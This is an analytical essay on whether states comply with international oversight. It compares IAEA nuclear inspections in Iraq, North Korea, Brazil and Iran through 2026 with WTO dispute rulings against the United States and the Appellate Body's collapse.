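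Japan is better evidence, because it has a large nuclear industry, tonnes of plutonium and nuclear-armed neighbours. It accepts some of the world's most intensive inspections, and according to Shimizu, the agency has concluded every year since 2004 that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Each of the three motives could explain this. Japan imports its uranium and relies on the United States for defence, so it would lose a great deal by expelling the inspectors. It also has strong domestic opposition to nuclear weapons, dating from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has needed to threaten Japan to keep its plants open to inspectors, but its government might cooperate less if expelling them had no consequences.

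### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, Iraq appeared to be complying with the NPT. Inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared material where it should have been. Meanwhile, thousands of people were working on a secret weapons programme at other sites and in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Much of the programme concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, while power stations need a few per cent and bombs about 90 per cent. The inspectors had no practical way of finding plants that Iraq had not declared.

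Inspectors found Iraq's nuclear weapons programme because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and allowed inspectors to search anywhere. Iraqi officials still obstructed them. In June, soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment. In September, guards held a team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it had found documents about the nuclear programme. The Security Council backed the inspectors, who left with the documents, and the International Atomic Energy Agency dismantled the programme over the following years.

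Iraq is the best case for the view that inspection depends on force. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had agreed to safeguards and cheated on them, and only defeat made it open the hidden sites. But force later undermined inspection. Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for nearly four years. In 2003, the United States invaded even though the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and American investigators later confirmed that there had been none. Other governments could conclude that admitting inspectors would not protect them.

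The IAEA's members responded to the failure in Iraq with the Additional Protocol, an agreement the Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared plants at 24 hours' notice and take samples that may reveal traces of secret work. Without the protocol, the agency can check the material a state has declared but cannot give credible assurance that the state has declared everything.

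The Additional Protocol is voluntary, but 144 states had one in force by June 2025, and Guinea and Somalia have since joined them. Shimizu counts 140 states with both the protocol and a comprehensive agreement. According to the EU, the agency has concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use in 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others. Many of these states are small, but they also include Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea. Although a war exposed the weakness in the old rules, these countries agreed to stricter ones without being invaded.

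### South Africa's bombs and North Korea's plutonium

South Africa had more to reveal than Iraq did. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. The government dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and admitted inspectors, but did not tell them about the bombs until de Klerk announced in March 1993 that they had existed. South Africa then invited the inspectors to visit any site they wanted, and they went through years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check how much bomb material the country had made.

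Inspectors could hardly have forced anyone to give them that kind of help. They needed plant staff to find old records and explain the gaps, and Hurd says coercion cannot easily produce such initiative. But de Klerk's government had already decided it no longer wanted the bombs. The wars on South Africa's borders were ending, and the government hoped to end its international isolation. It may also not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress. Sanctions against apartheid had helped make the country's isolation damaging, so coercion may have influenced the decision to disarm even though no one used force to get inspectors in. South Africa signed an Additional Protocol on 13 September 2002 and brought it into force the same day, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*.

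North Korea wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It told IAEA inspectors that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Chemical analysis suggested that it had done so several times, so the IAEA asked to inspect two undeclared sites where it suspected North Korea was storing waste from this work. North Korea refused and, in March 1993, gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty.

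The United States considered bombing the reactor site at Yongbyon in 1994, but a war could have killed huge numbers of people in South Korea, so it negotiated instead. Under a deal reached that October, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors, and inspectors monitored the freeze at Yongbyon for eight years. In 2002, the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

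The exchange achieved more than the referral, since North Korea stopped making plutonium while the deal lasted. But it gave inspectors no general right to look for an enrichment programme elsewhere. And because the freeze depended on continuing aid, inspectors lost access soon after the deal failed. Supporters of coercion could reply that nobody really tried it before North Korea had the bomb, because the only threat large enough to work would have endangered Seoul.

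### Brazil's objection to unequal rules

Brazil accepts inspections but refuses the Additional Protocol, which it has long argued is unfair. The NPT obliges the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until those powers had made progress. The nuclear powers also have more freedom under the protocol. The United States signed its own version in 1998, brought it into force only in 2009 and can exclude sites on national security grounds.

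Inspectors still work in Brazil, although neither it nor its neighbour Argentina has an Additional Protocol in force. A joint agency that the two countries set up in 1991 to inspect each other's plants works alongside the IAEA. In the year to June 2025, the IAEA approved a new system of seals and surveillance for a used-fuel storage site in Brazil. Mutual inspection resembles the assurance problem, in which each side will hold back if it can see that the other is doing so.

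This looks like a case of perceived legitimacy, since Brazil accepts the rules it agreed to and rejects an extra burden that it considers unjust. But the fairness argument also suits its interests. Brazil has developed its own centrifuges, and in 2004 it kept inspectors from seeing parts of them, to protect commercial secrets, it said. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil's sincerity would be easier to judge if the nuclear powers made large cuts to their arsenals and it then had to decide whether to accept the protocol. Its refusal breaks no rule, and the exporting countries weakened their main means of pressure in 2011, when they agreed to accept the joint agency as a temporary alternative to the protocol when selling enrichment technology.

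### What Iran traded for sanctions relief

In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Some reactors well suited to making plutonium use heavy water. Iran then negotiated with Britain, France and Germany and began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in December 2003, but never brought it into force. In February 2006, the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month. The Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear activities and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

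The sanctions were costly, but Iran went on installing centrifuges. In 2015, it eventually made a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear activities over 15 years and admit inspectors in return for the lifting of economic sanctions, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. It shut down most of its centrifuges, agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 per cent and shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad. In January 2016, it resumed applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts, which Iran's ordinary safeguards agreement did not require.

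By the test used for fuel supplies, much of this bargain was coercive, because other states were offering to restore trade they had cut off. But Iran could get something specific by complying. The deal also had an unusually strong penalty, known as snapback. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken its commitments, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran from the sanctions.

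President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within its limits. Critics of the deal pointed to an archive that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran that January. The Jerusalem Post (2026) argues that the archive proved Iran was hiding the military side of its programme while complying with significant parts of the deal. After the withdrawal, the United States restored its own sanctions. Iran waited about a year before exceeding the limits.

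In February 2021, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had. An agreement that September was supposed to restore monitoring at the Karaj workshop, but by November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had complained that Iran had not honoured it. Iran also began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Even so, inspectors kept visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring the uranium there.

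### The finding and the strikes

The agency had meanwhile spent years investigating traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025, the Board found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the inspectors have never seen the plant.

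The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

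Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power station at the end of August. In Cairo on 9 September, Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed on procedures for inspections at all declared facilities, including the damaged ones. By then, Britain, France and Germany had triggered the snapback of UN sanctions, which returned later that month. Inspectors got back into many undamaged plants, as Grossi told the Board in November (IAEA 2025), but Iran took no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement.

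On 20 November, the Board demanded that Iran comply fully and account for its uranium. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, notes that Iran had already declared the agreement void, so the resolution probably did less damage than the timing suggests.

The agency kept asking for access. On 2 February 2026, Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to check the material there. Iran repeated its position the same day. Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February to advise on verification. On 28 February, the United States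 and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped all verification work in the country for the second time in nine months.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, reports that Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location, but that inspectors had visited only Bushehr since the February attacks, from 1 to 3 June. The agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the 2025 war began, and its inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. It could no longer say how much was left or where it was. The stock contained up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, and the IAEA treats 25 kg of that isotope in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb. With further enrichment, the stock could make about ten bombs.

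### The Board meets in November 2026

For a few days in June 2026, inspections seemed likely to resume. The United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected the inspectors to return, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). The talks then stalled. On 9 September, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Russia and China voted against. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to any new penalty.

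When the Board met again in the week of 16 November, Grossi told it that Bushehr was the only site inspectors had visited in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to visiting the bombed sites. Iran blamed the attacks and the threat of more for the lack of visits. It argued that the United States, as a Board member, would inevitably learn what inspectors found, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information for further strikes (The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). It also objected to an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme.

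The IAEA had suggested "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran said it was committed to resuming safeguards once conditions allowed. But Press TV's *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) reported that on 29 November Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's nuclear program, ruled out inspections of attacked or threatened sites as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes. On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi had told the IAEA Board that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities and had cited resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of international law, but Iran wanted an explicit condemnation of the attackers, one of which sits on the Board.

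### Did force come too late, or destroy the access?

The changes in access since 2003 don't follow the amount of pressure on Iran in any simple way:

| Period | What Iran faced | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006 | Negotiations and the risk of a referral | Declared plants, plus other sites under the Additional Protocol |
| February 2006 to January 2016 | A referral, then UN sanctions | Mainly declared plants |
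| January 2016 to February 2021 | Sanctions relief, then renewed US sanctions from 2018 | Declared plants, other sites and centrifuge workshops |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | US sanctions | Declared plants, including the 60 per cent stockpile |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | The aftermath of the first strikes and renewed UN sanctions | Bushehr at first, then many undamaged plants |
| March to November 2026 | The second attacks, continuing war and threats of more | Bushehr |

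One could argue from the years before the bombing that force came too late. Iran closed its workshops to inspectors in February 2021 and faced no new UN sanctions for more than four years. The Board took until June 2025 to make a formal finding about failures it dated to 2019. By then, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs. Britain, France and Germany could have triggered snapback at any time but waited until August 2025, after the war. On this view, inspectors were already losing the information they needed most, and a well-timed penalty might have stopped that loss before anyone resorted to bombing.

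The record gives only weak evidence that earlier UN sanctions would have worked. Iran reduced access after the 2006 referral, and might well have expelled the inspectors in 2021 if the Europeans had triggered snapback. It was also already under severe American sanctions, and after 2018 it had no reliable way to get them lifted by complying.

The case that force destroyed access rests on simpler evidence. On 12 June 2025, inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and had recently measured nearly all of the most dangerous uranium. Within a day, they had lost track of it. Access to undamaged plants partly recovered by November, then collapsed again after the second attacks. The recovery suggests Iran had not decided to end inspections for good, at least at the undamaged sites.

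Iran's explanation is not wholly convincing, though. Ten of its declared facilities outside Bushehr escaped damage in the 2025 strikes, so rubble doesn't explain why inspectors couldn't enter them in 2026. Grossi has pointed out that his inspectors worked throughout the war in Ukraine. Attacks in 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor, yet Iran admitted inspectors there in June. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, argues that Iran can arrange inspections when it thinks they are in its interests. Bushehr fits that argument. The reactor runs on Russian fuel and has little to do with making bombs, so Iran gains by keeping it under safeguards and reveals almost nothing. But Bushehr also fits Iran's stated fear, because the reactor's location is already known, while an inspector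 who found the missing uranium could help someone bomb it.

That fear changes how a threat works. Let *r* be the chance of an attack if Iran refuses inspectors, *a* the chance if it admits them, *F* the harm from an attack and *C* the other costs of letting them in. The threat gives Iran a reason to open its plants only if

(*r* − *a*) × *F* > *C*.

If Iran's leaders think an attack is 40 per cent likely whatever they do, the left side is zero, and threatening a more destructive attack does not change it. If they think inspection reports would help the attackers choose targets, *a* may be higher than *r*, and threatening a more destructive attack then gives them more reason to refuse. The 2025 bombing began one day after a Board finding, and the 2026 attacks began two days after talks that Grossi had attended, so Iran has some reason to doubt that dealing with the agency makes it safer.

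The strikes have so far failed to get inspectors into plants, but restoring access was not their only purpose. They also destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants inspectors knew were operating, and a government that cared mostly about delaying an Iranian bomb might accept losing the inspectors in return. Whether that was worth it depends largely on the missing uranium. The agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it can't check.

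Force produced a different result in Iraq in 1991 because the war ended with a ceasefire that required inspection, and because the Security Council, including the Soviet Union and China, was willing to insist on it. Other air strikes have a poor record of gaining access for inspectors. After Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear work to the secret plants that inspectors later missed. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria cleared the site, allowed one visit and then refused further cooperation for years. The memorandum of June 2026 might have led to an arrangement more like the Iraqi ceasefire, but as of late November the United States and Iran had not agreed on terms, and the Security Council was too divided to impose any.

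## Whether the strongest members obey rulings against them

The United States voluntarily lets the IAEA inspect its civilian nuclear plants and has given up little by doing so. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has demanded more. Between 1995 and 2015, WTO panels and judges ruled against the United States 58 times, often over measures that protected powerful industries, and it eventually complied with most of these rulings. But from 2016, the United States blocked the appointment of judges until the WTO's appeals court could no longer hear cases.

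### From complaint to retaliation

Only governments can bring WTO disputes, so a company that loses sales to an illegal tariff has to persuade its government to act. The government first asks for consultations. If these fail to settle the matter within 60 days, it can request a panel, usually three trade experts, to decide whether the other country has broken WTO rules. The accused country can object once, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless every member, including the one complaining, agrees to drop it. Members adopt the panel's report in the same way, so adoption is practically automatic, since the winner would have to agree to reject it. Under the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a losing government could block a ruling by withholding its consent.

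Either side could then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges, three of whom heard each case. A country that lost received a deadline for changing its policy. *Legalization and Compliance* (Kucik, Peritz and Puig, 2022) reports that the deadline fell on average 335 days after the ruling. If the two sides disagreed about whether the change was enough, a compliance panel decided.

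The last step is authorised retaliation, in which the WTO permits the winner to impose trade penalties, usually higher tariffs, on a loser that does not comply. The annual value of these penalties must match the trade harm the winner is suffering. The WTO collects no fines and cannot order compensation for past losses. Reich (2017) points out in *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* that this rewards delay, because the loser keeps whatever it gained before retaliation began.

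Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $100 million a year to the government that imposes it. If the case takes three years, the government gains $300 million before it faces any penalty. If retaliation then costs it $60 million a year, it is still better off keeping the tariff. Downs and colleagues argued that a penalty must cost the violator at least as much as it gained, but WTO rules base the penalty on the losses of the country that won the case.

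The United States pushed hard for the WTO's dispute procedure. In the 1980s, it had punished trading partners whenever it judged that they were breaking the rules, which Europe and Japan resented. Brewster and Chilton, in *Supplying Compliance*, describe the procedure as a compromise in which Washington got binding rulings backed by retaliation and its trading partners got a ban on retaliating without permission.

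### How often the losers comply

Estimates of compliance range from just under half to more than four-fifths. Davey (2009) gives the highest estimate in *Compliance Problems in WTO Dispute Settlement*, calling the system's record excellent overall but finding the promptness and completeness of losers' compliance less impressive.

| Study | Rulings covered | What counts as compliance | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
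| Davey | 58 disputes from the WTO's first ten years | The loser carried out the ruling, even if late | 83 per cent |
| Reich | 141 disputes with at least one violation, 1995–2015 | No winner asked for permission to retaliate | About 80 per cent |
| Brewster and Chilton | 37 US defeats in disputes filed before 2012 | Congressional researchers did not list the case as unresolved in 2012 | 65 per cent |
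| Kucik and colleagues | 158 adverse rulings, 1995–2015 | The loser changed its policy by the deadline | Just under 50 per cent |

Late compliance accounts for much of the difference. Davey's own rate falls to about 60 per cent if only timely compliance counts. Reich's method also counts a case as compliance if the winner never requested retaliation. According to Brewster and Chilton, the United States had taken no steps by 2012 to comply in a dispute with the EU over the trademark for Havana Club rum. The case still counts as a success because it does not appear in Reich's list of retaliation requests. Reich acknowledges that winners sometimes decide not to request retaliation for political reasons, but suggests that these cases may be offset by others in which the loser complied after a request.

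The strongest members have some of the worst records. In Kucik and colleagues' data, the United States met its deadline in 26 of 58 cases, the EU in 7 of 28 and Japan in 1 of 6. China met it in 7 of 10, South Korea in 6 of 7 and India in all 5. Davey found a similar pattern in the first decade, when developing countries complied on time in more than 80 per cent of cases and a group of rich members did so in 50 per cent. Of the 38 requests to retaliate that Reich counted, 26 were against the United States, a far larger share than its share of defeats.

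US compliance depended heavily on which branch of government had to act. Brewster and Chilton found that needing a vote in Congress raised the probability of non-compliance by 42 to 63 percentage points, depending on which other factors they controlled for. A president can withdraw a tariff alone and has to deal with foreign leaders afterwards, while members of Congress may win votes by defying a foreign court. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 37 cases, but the difference between the branches makes it hard to attribute a single motive to the United States.

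### What a compliance rate leaves out

Most illegal trade barriers never become WTO cases. Suppose 1,000 barriers break the rules and other governments challenge 20 of them. Eight of the accused governments back down during consultations, and nine of the 12 that go on to lose comply. The compliance rate for rulings is 75 per cent, but complaints have removed only 17 of the 1,000 barriers.

The real proportions may be similar. Kucik and colleagues report that governments adopted more than 12,000 protectionist policies between 2009 and 2020, while WTO members filed 220 disputes. Many of those policies were probably legal, so the comparison exaggerates the number of unchallenged violations.

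The choice of cases can bias the compliance rate in either direction. Easy disputes tend to settle early, which leaves the stubborn ones for a ruling and makes compliance look worse than it is. But governments also avoid cases they expect to gain nothing from. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma, 2026) describes the typical complaint as one with an organised industry behind it and a government that has the lawyers and the power to retaliate. Poor countries may never sue the United States, for fear of losing aid or goodwill. If most winners can hurt the loser, a high compliance rate may partly reflect their strength and would be a poor guide to how the loser would treat a weaker opponent.

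No study of rulings can count the tariffs that governments never imposed because they expected to lose. This may be the system's largest effect.

### Steel and cotton

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on many kinds of imported steel. He planned to keep these safeguards for three years to give the American steel industry time to adjust. The EU and seven other members of the World Trade Organization complained. On 10 November 2003, the organization's Appellate Body ruled against the United States, and the EU prepared to put tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American exports, including goods from states that Bush needed to win in the next election, such as citrus fruit from Florida. Bush ended the steel tariffs on 4 December.

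Davey thinks the EU's threat of retaliation played a major role, and the timing makes that hard to doubt. But American carmakers and other steel users had also been complaining about the cost, and Bush, who said the tariffs had done their job, could end them without a vote in Congress. The ruling mattered too, because the EU had made its retaliation conditional on it. A European tariff increase in 2002 would have looked like an attack, and the United States might have responded with another increase of its own. By late 2003, the same European increase was a lawful response that the United States had agreed to in advance. The steel tariffs had still lasted for 21 of the planned 36 months.

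Brazil's case against American cotton subsidies took much longer. Brazil complained in 2002 that payments to American growers were depressing world prices, and a panel largely agreed in 2004. According to the US Congressional Research Service, Congress abolished one programme in 2006, but Brazil said the changes were inadequate, and a compliance panel agreed. Brazil announced retaliation for the year from April 2010 against up to $829.3 million of American goods and rights, including $268.3 million in areas such as patents and copyrights.

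The United States then offered to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazil's cotton industry if Brazil delayed retaliation while Congress worked on its next farm law. Meanwhile, it continued to support American cotton growers. The payments to the fund came to nearly $496 million before the United States stopped them in October 2013. A year later, it made a final payment of $300 million. In return, Brazil gave up its right to retaliate and agreed not to challenge American cotton support while the new farm law was in force.

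Under the 2014 law, cotton growers lost the price and income support that other farmers kept, and received subsidised insurance instead. IATP, an American farm policy institute, still called the settlement Brazil's "unconditional surrender". That seems too harsh, since few countries have made the United States pay nearly $800 million and rewrite a farm subsidy. But the United States kept much of the illegal support for a decade after it lost. The annual payment was less than a fifth of the retaliation that Brazil had announced, so it was a cheap way to delay compliance.

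### A small winner and a stubborn loser

Antigua and Barbuda has fewer than 100,000 people and once had a large online gambling industry that depended on American customers. In 2003, it complained to the World Trade Organization that US laws were shutting its companies out. The WTO's Appellate Body accepted most of the American defence that the laws protected public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. In 2007, a compliance panel found that the United States had not complied with the ruling.

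Antigua asked to impose $3.443 billion a year in retaliation, and the arbitrators allowed $21 million. Higher tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend American intellectual property rights instead. WTO members gave final permission in 2013, but Antigua kept seeking a settlement. The Office of the US Trade Representative lists the case as pending (*Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*).

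The United States responded to the ruling in 2007 by announcing that it would withdraw gambling from the list of services it had promised to open to foreigners, which WTO rules allow if a member compensates those affected. It reached compensation deals with the EU, Japan and Canada, but not with Antigua, which had won the case. A government that obeyed rulings because it accepted the judges' authority would have had little reason to treat the winners of trade disputes differently according to their size.

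Europe's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones shows that a powerful country can also win a ruling and fail to secure compliance. In 1998, the Appellate Body found that the EU had no adequate scientific assessment of the risk. From 1999, the United States put 100 per cent duties on European products worth $116.8 million a year, including Roquefort cheese, and Canada retaliated on a smaller scale. The EU kept the ban. It commissioned more studies, adopted a new law in 2003 and said that it now complied, which the United States denied. The dispute eased in 2009 when the EU agreed to import more hormone-free beef.

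European consumers distrusted the meat, and politicians had little to gain by telling them that trade judges in Geneva considered it safe enough. The penalty was also tiny for the EU's economy. Yet the EU kept trying to make its law comply with the ruling, at least on paper, instead of announcing that it would disobey. By Hurd's test, such excuses suggest that it felt answerable to the rule, though it also had good reason to avoid setting an example for the United States.

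### Whether retaliation explains the ordinary cases

By 2009, winners had retaliated in only four WTO disputes, but losers may have complied in many others because they expected retaliation. If so, losers that sold a lot to the winner should have complied more readily, since the winner could do them more damage. Brewster and Chilton found no clear sign of this in American cases, and Kucik and colleagues found none across all WTO members. But Kucik and colleagues also found that a loser was less likely to comply on time when its economy was large compared with the winner's. This is consistent with the view that coercion drives compliance, and with what happened to Antigua.

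Self-interest probably explains much of the rest. The United States lost cases but also brought many of its own, and a government that wants others to obey rulings in its favor has a reason to accept some defeats.

### How the appeals court stopped working

American officials complained for years that the Appellate Body was inventing rules. The most bitter arguments were about anti-dumping duties, extra tariffs on goods that a foreign company exports for less than it charges at home. The United States used a method called zeroing to calculate them. Suppose a foreign company charges $100 for a tonne of steel at home, and sells one tonne in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average, it is not dumping. With zeroing, American officials count the $10 shortfall on the first tonne but treat the $10 surplus on the second as zero, so they find dumping that averages $5 a tonne.

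The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing, although the treaty does not mention it by name. It extended its earlier decisions in a 2008 case that Mexico brought, and told panels to follow them. The United States replied that governments had never agreed to a system of binding precedent. It missed its deadline to comply and reached only a partial settlement, four years late.

Kucik and colleagues tested whether extending precedent to new areas of law reduces compliance with rulings. They classified about 5,600 uses of earlier decisions and found that two-thirds of the Appellate Body reports that relied on precedent extended it in this way. They estimate that the chance of timely compliance fell from 51 per cent for rulings with no extensions to 23 per cent for rulings with about seven. In anti-dumping cases, the United States complied with 38 per cent of rulings that did not extend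 precedent and 18 per cent of those that did.

This is probably the best evidence that overstepping their mandate can make judges less likely to be obeyed. But a ruling that stretches a rule usually also makes the loser give up more. The United States may have resisted these rulings because it thought the judges had no right to make them, because complying meant giving up a lot, or both.

In 2016, the Obama administration blocked a second term on the WTO's Appellate Body for the South Korean judge Seung Wha Chang. The Trump administration then blocked every appointment, which it could do because WTO members appoint judges by consensus. From 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body no longer had the three judges it needed to hear a new appeal. Pelc notes in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?* that the Biden administration continued the blockade, so the objection comes from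 both parties.

A country that loses before a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, which now has no judges. The WTO cannot adopt the panel's report while the appeal is pending, so the winner never gets permission to retaliate. Losers had appealed 32 panel reports "into the void" by April 2025, according to Wikipedia's *Appellate Body*. The United States appealed another in February 2026, over tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). Indonesia also appealed a ruling against its limits on nickel exports, and India appealed one against its sugar subsidies.

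Some losing members have accepted rulings they could have escaped. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) lists these cases for 2020 to 2022, along with the appeals. Even the United States accepted a ruling in 2021 on its import duties on Spanish olives, although a compliance panel later found that it had not fully complied. Accepting a report is therefore a smaller concession than it seems, because the loser can still delay carrying it out.

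### Steel again, and then everything else

In 2018, President Trump imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, this time citing national security. WTO rules let a member take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in a war or other international emergency. The United States argued that each government must judge this for itself. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected that argument and found no such emergency. The United States said the rulings would not lead it to remove the tariffs, and appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case.

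The comparison with 2003 suggests that coercion alone does not explain compliance. In 2018, the EU went beyond threatening retaliation and put tariffs on about €2.8 billion of American goods, and China, Canada and others retaliated too. The United States kept its steel tariffs, later replaced those on European steel with a quota arrangement, and raised the general rate to 50 per cent in 2025. Retaliation at least as large had much less effect than it had under Bush because the White House now wanted the tariffs more and cared less about being in breach.

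From April 2025, the United States used a law on national emergencies to charge duties of at least 10 per cent, and sometimes much more, on most imports from nearly every country. These duties broke the tariff ceilings it had accepted at the WTO. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs. The administration stopped collecting the duties, although they were the centrepiece of its trade policy, and turned to other laws. It had never obeyed a WTO panel in this way.

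One of those other laws was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the basis for the unilateral penalties of the 1980s. Brazil now faces a 25 per cent duty on most of its goods and another of 12.5 per cent after an investigation into forced labour. It requested a panel on 24 November, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Brazil can get its panel by asking again. But if it wins, the United States can appeal, which would leave Brazil without the authorised retaliation it used to bargain in the cotton dispute.

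MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) reports that other members are also relying more on security exceptions, which the WTO's annual report lists among the system's problems. Members still filed 13 new disputes in 2025, up from ten the year before. A panel ruling can help the winner even if the loser ignores it, because it gives the winner a better argument in negotiations.

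### Why the United States withdrew its support

The US government says the Appellate Body lost its legitimacy by exceeding its powers. In October 2026, US delegates gave the WTO 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019. Some independent scholars accept part of this complaint, and Kucik and colleagues' results suggest that overreach did real harm. The cruder complaint that the judges were biased against the United States has little support. According to Kucik's *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, the United States lost 89 per cent of the disputes it defended, compared with an average of 92 per cent for all members.

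Overreach does not seem to be the United States' only objection, since members have offered a court with narrower powers and there is still no agreement. Formal negotiations on dispute settlement missed their 2024 deadline, and by September 2026 delegates had agreed only that they needed to study the system's history again. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) reports that the United States objected when the chair tried to summarise members' positions in October. The wider talks on WTO reform now aim for some kind of outcome at the ministerial conference in 2028. Overreach by appeal judges also does not seem to justify ignoring the panels that ruled on steel in 2022, when there were no appeal judges.

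American interests had changed. In the early 1990s, Washington expected binding rulings to open foreign markets. It then became the most frequent target of complaints, facing 165 of the 327 that Comerma counts against the United States, the EU, China and Russia up to September 2025. It also came to believe that WTO rules could not restrain China's state-backed industries, and both US parties began to favour industrial policies that those rules restrict. Pelc found that the current US trade profile does not resemble those of countries that choose to accept an enforceable appeals system. On this account, Washington's support for the court depended on whether it expected to gain from it.

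The third explanation is that nobody could make the United States stay. A member that blocks an appointment faces no penalty. On 24 November Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, without success. But the United States was at least as hard to coerce in 1995, when it helped to create the court, and in 2003, when it obeyed the ruling on steel. Its power explains how it could disable the court for seven years, but not why it started. China did win a reduction in American tariffs in 2025 without using a WTO ruling, by imposing tariffs of its own and restricting exports of rare earth metals that American factories needed.

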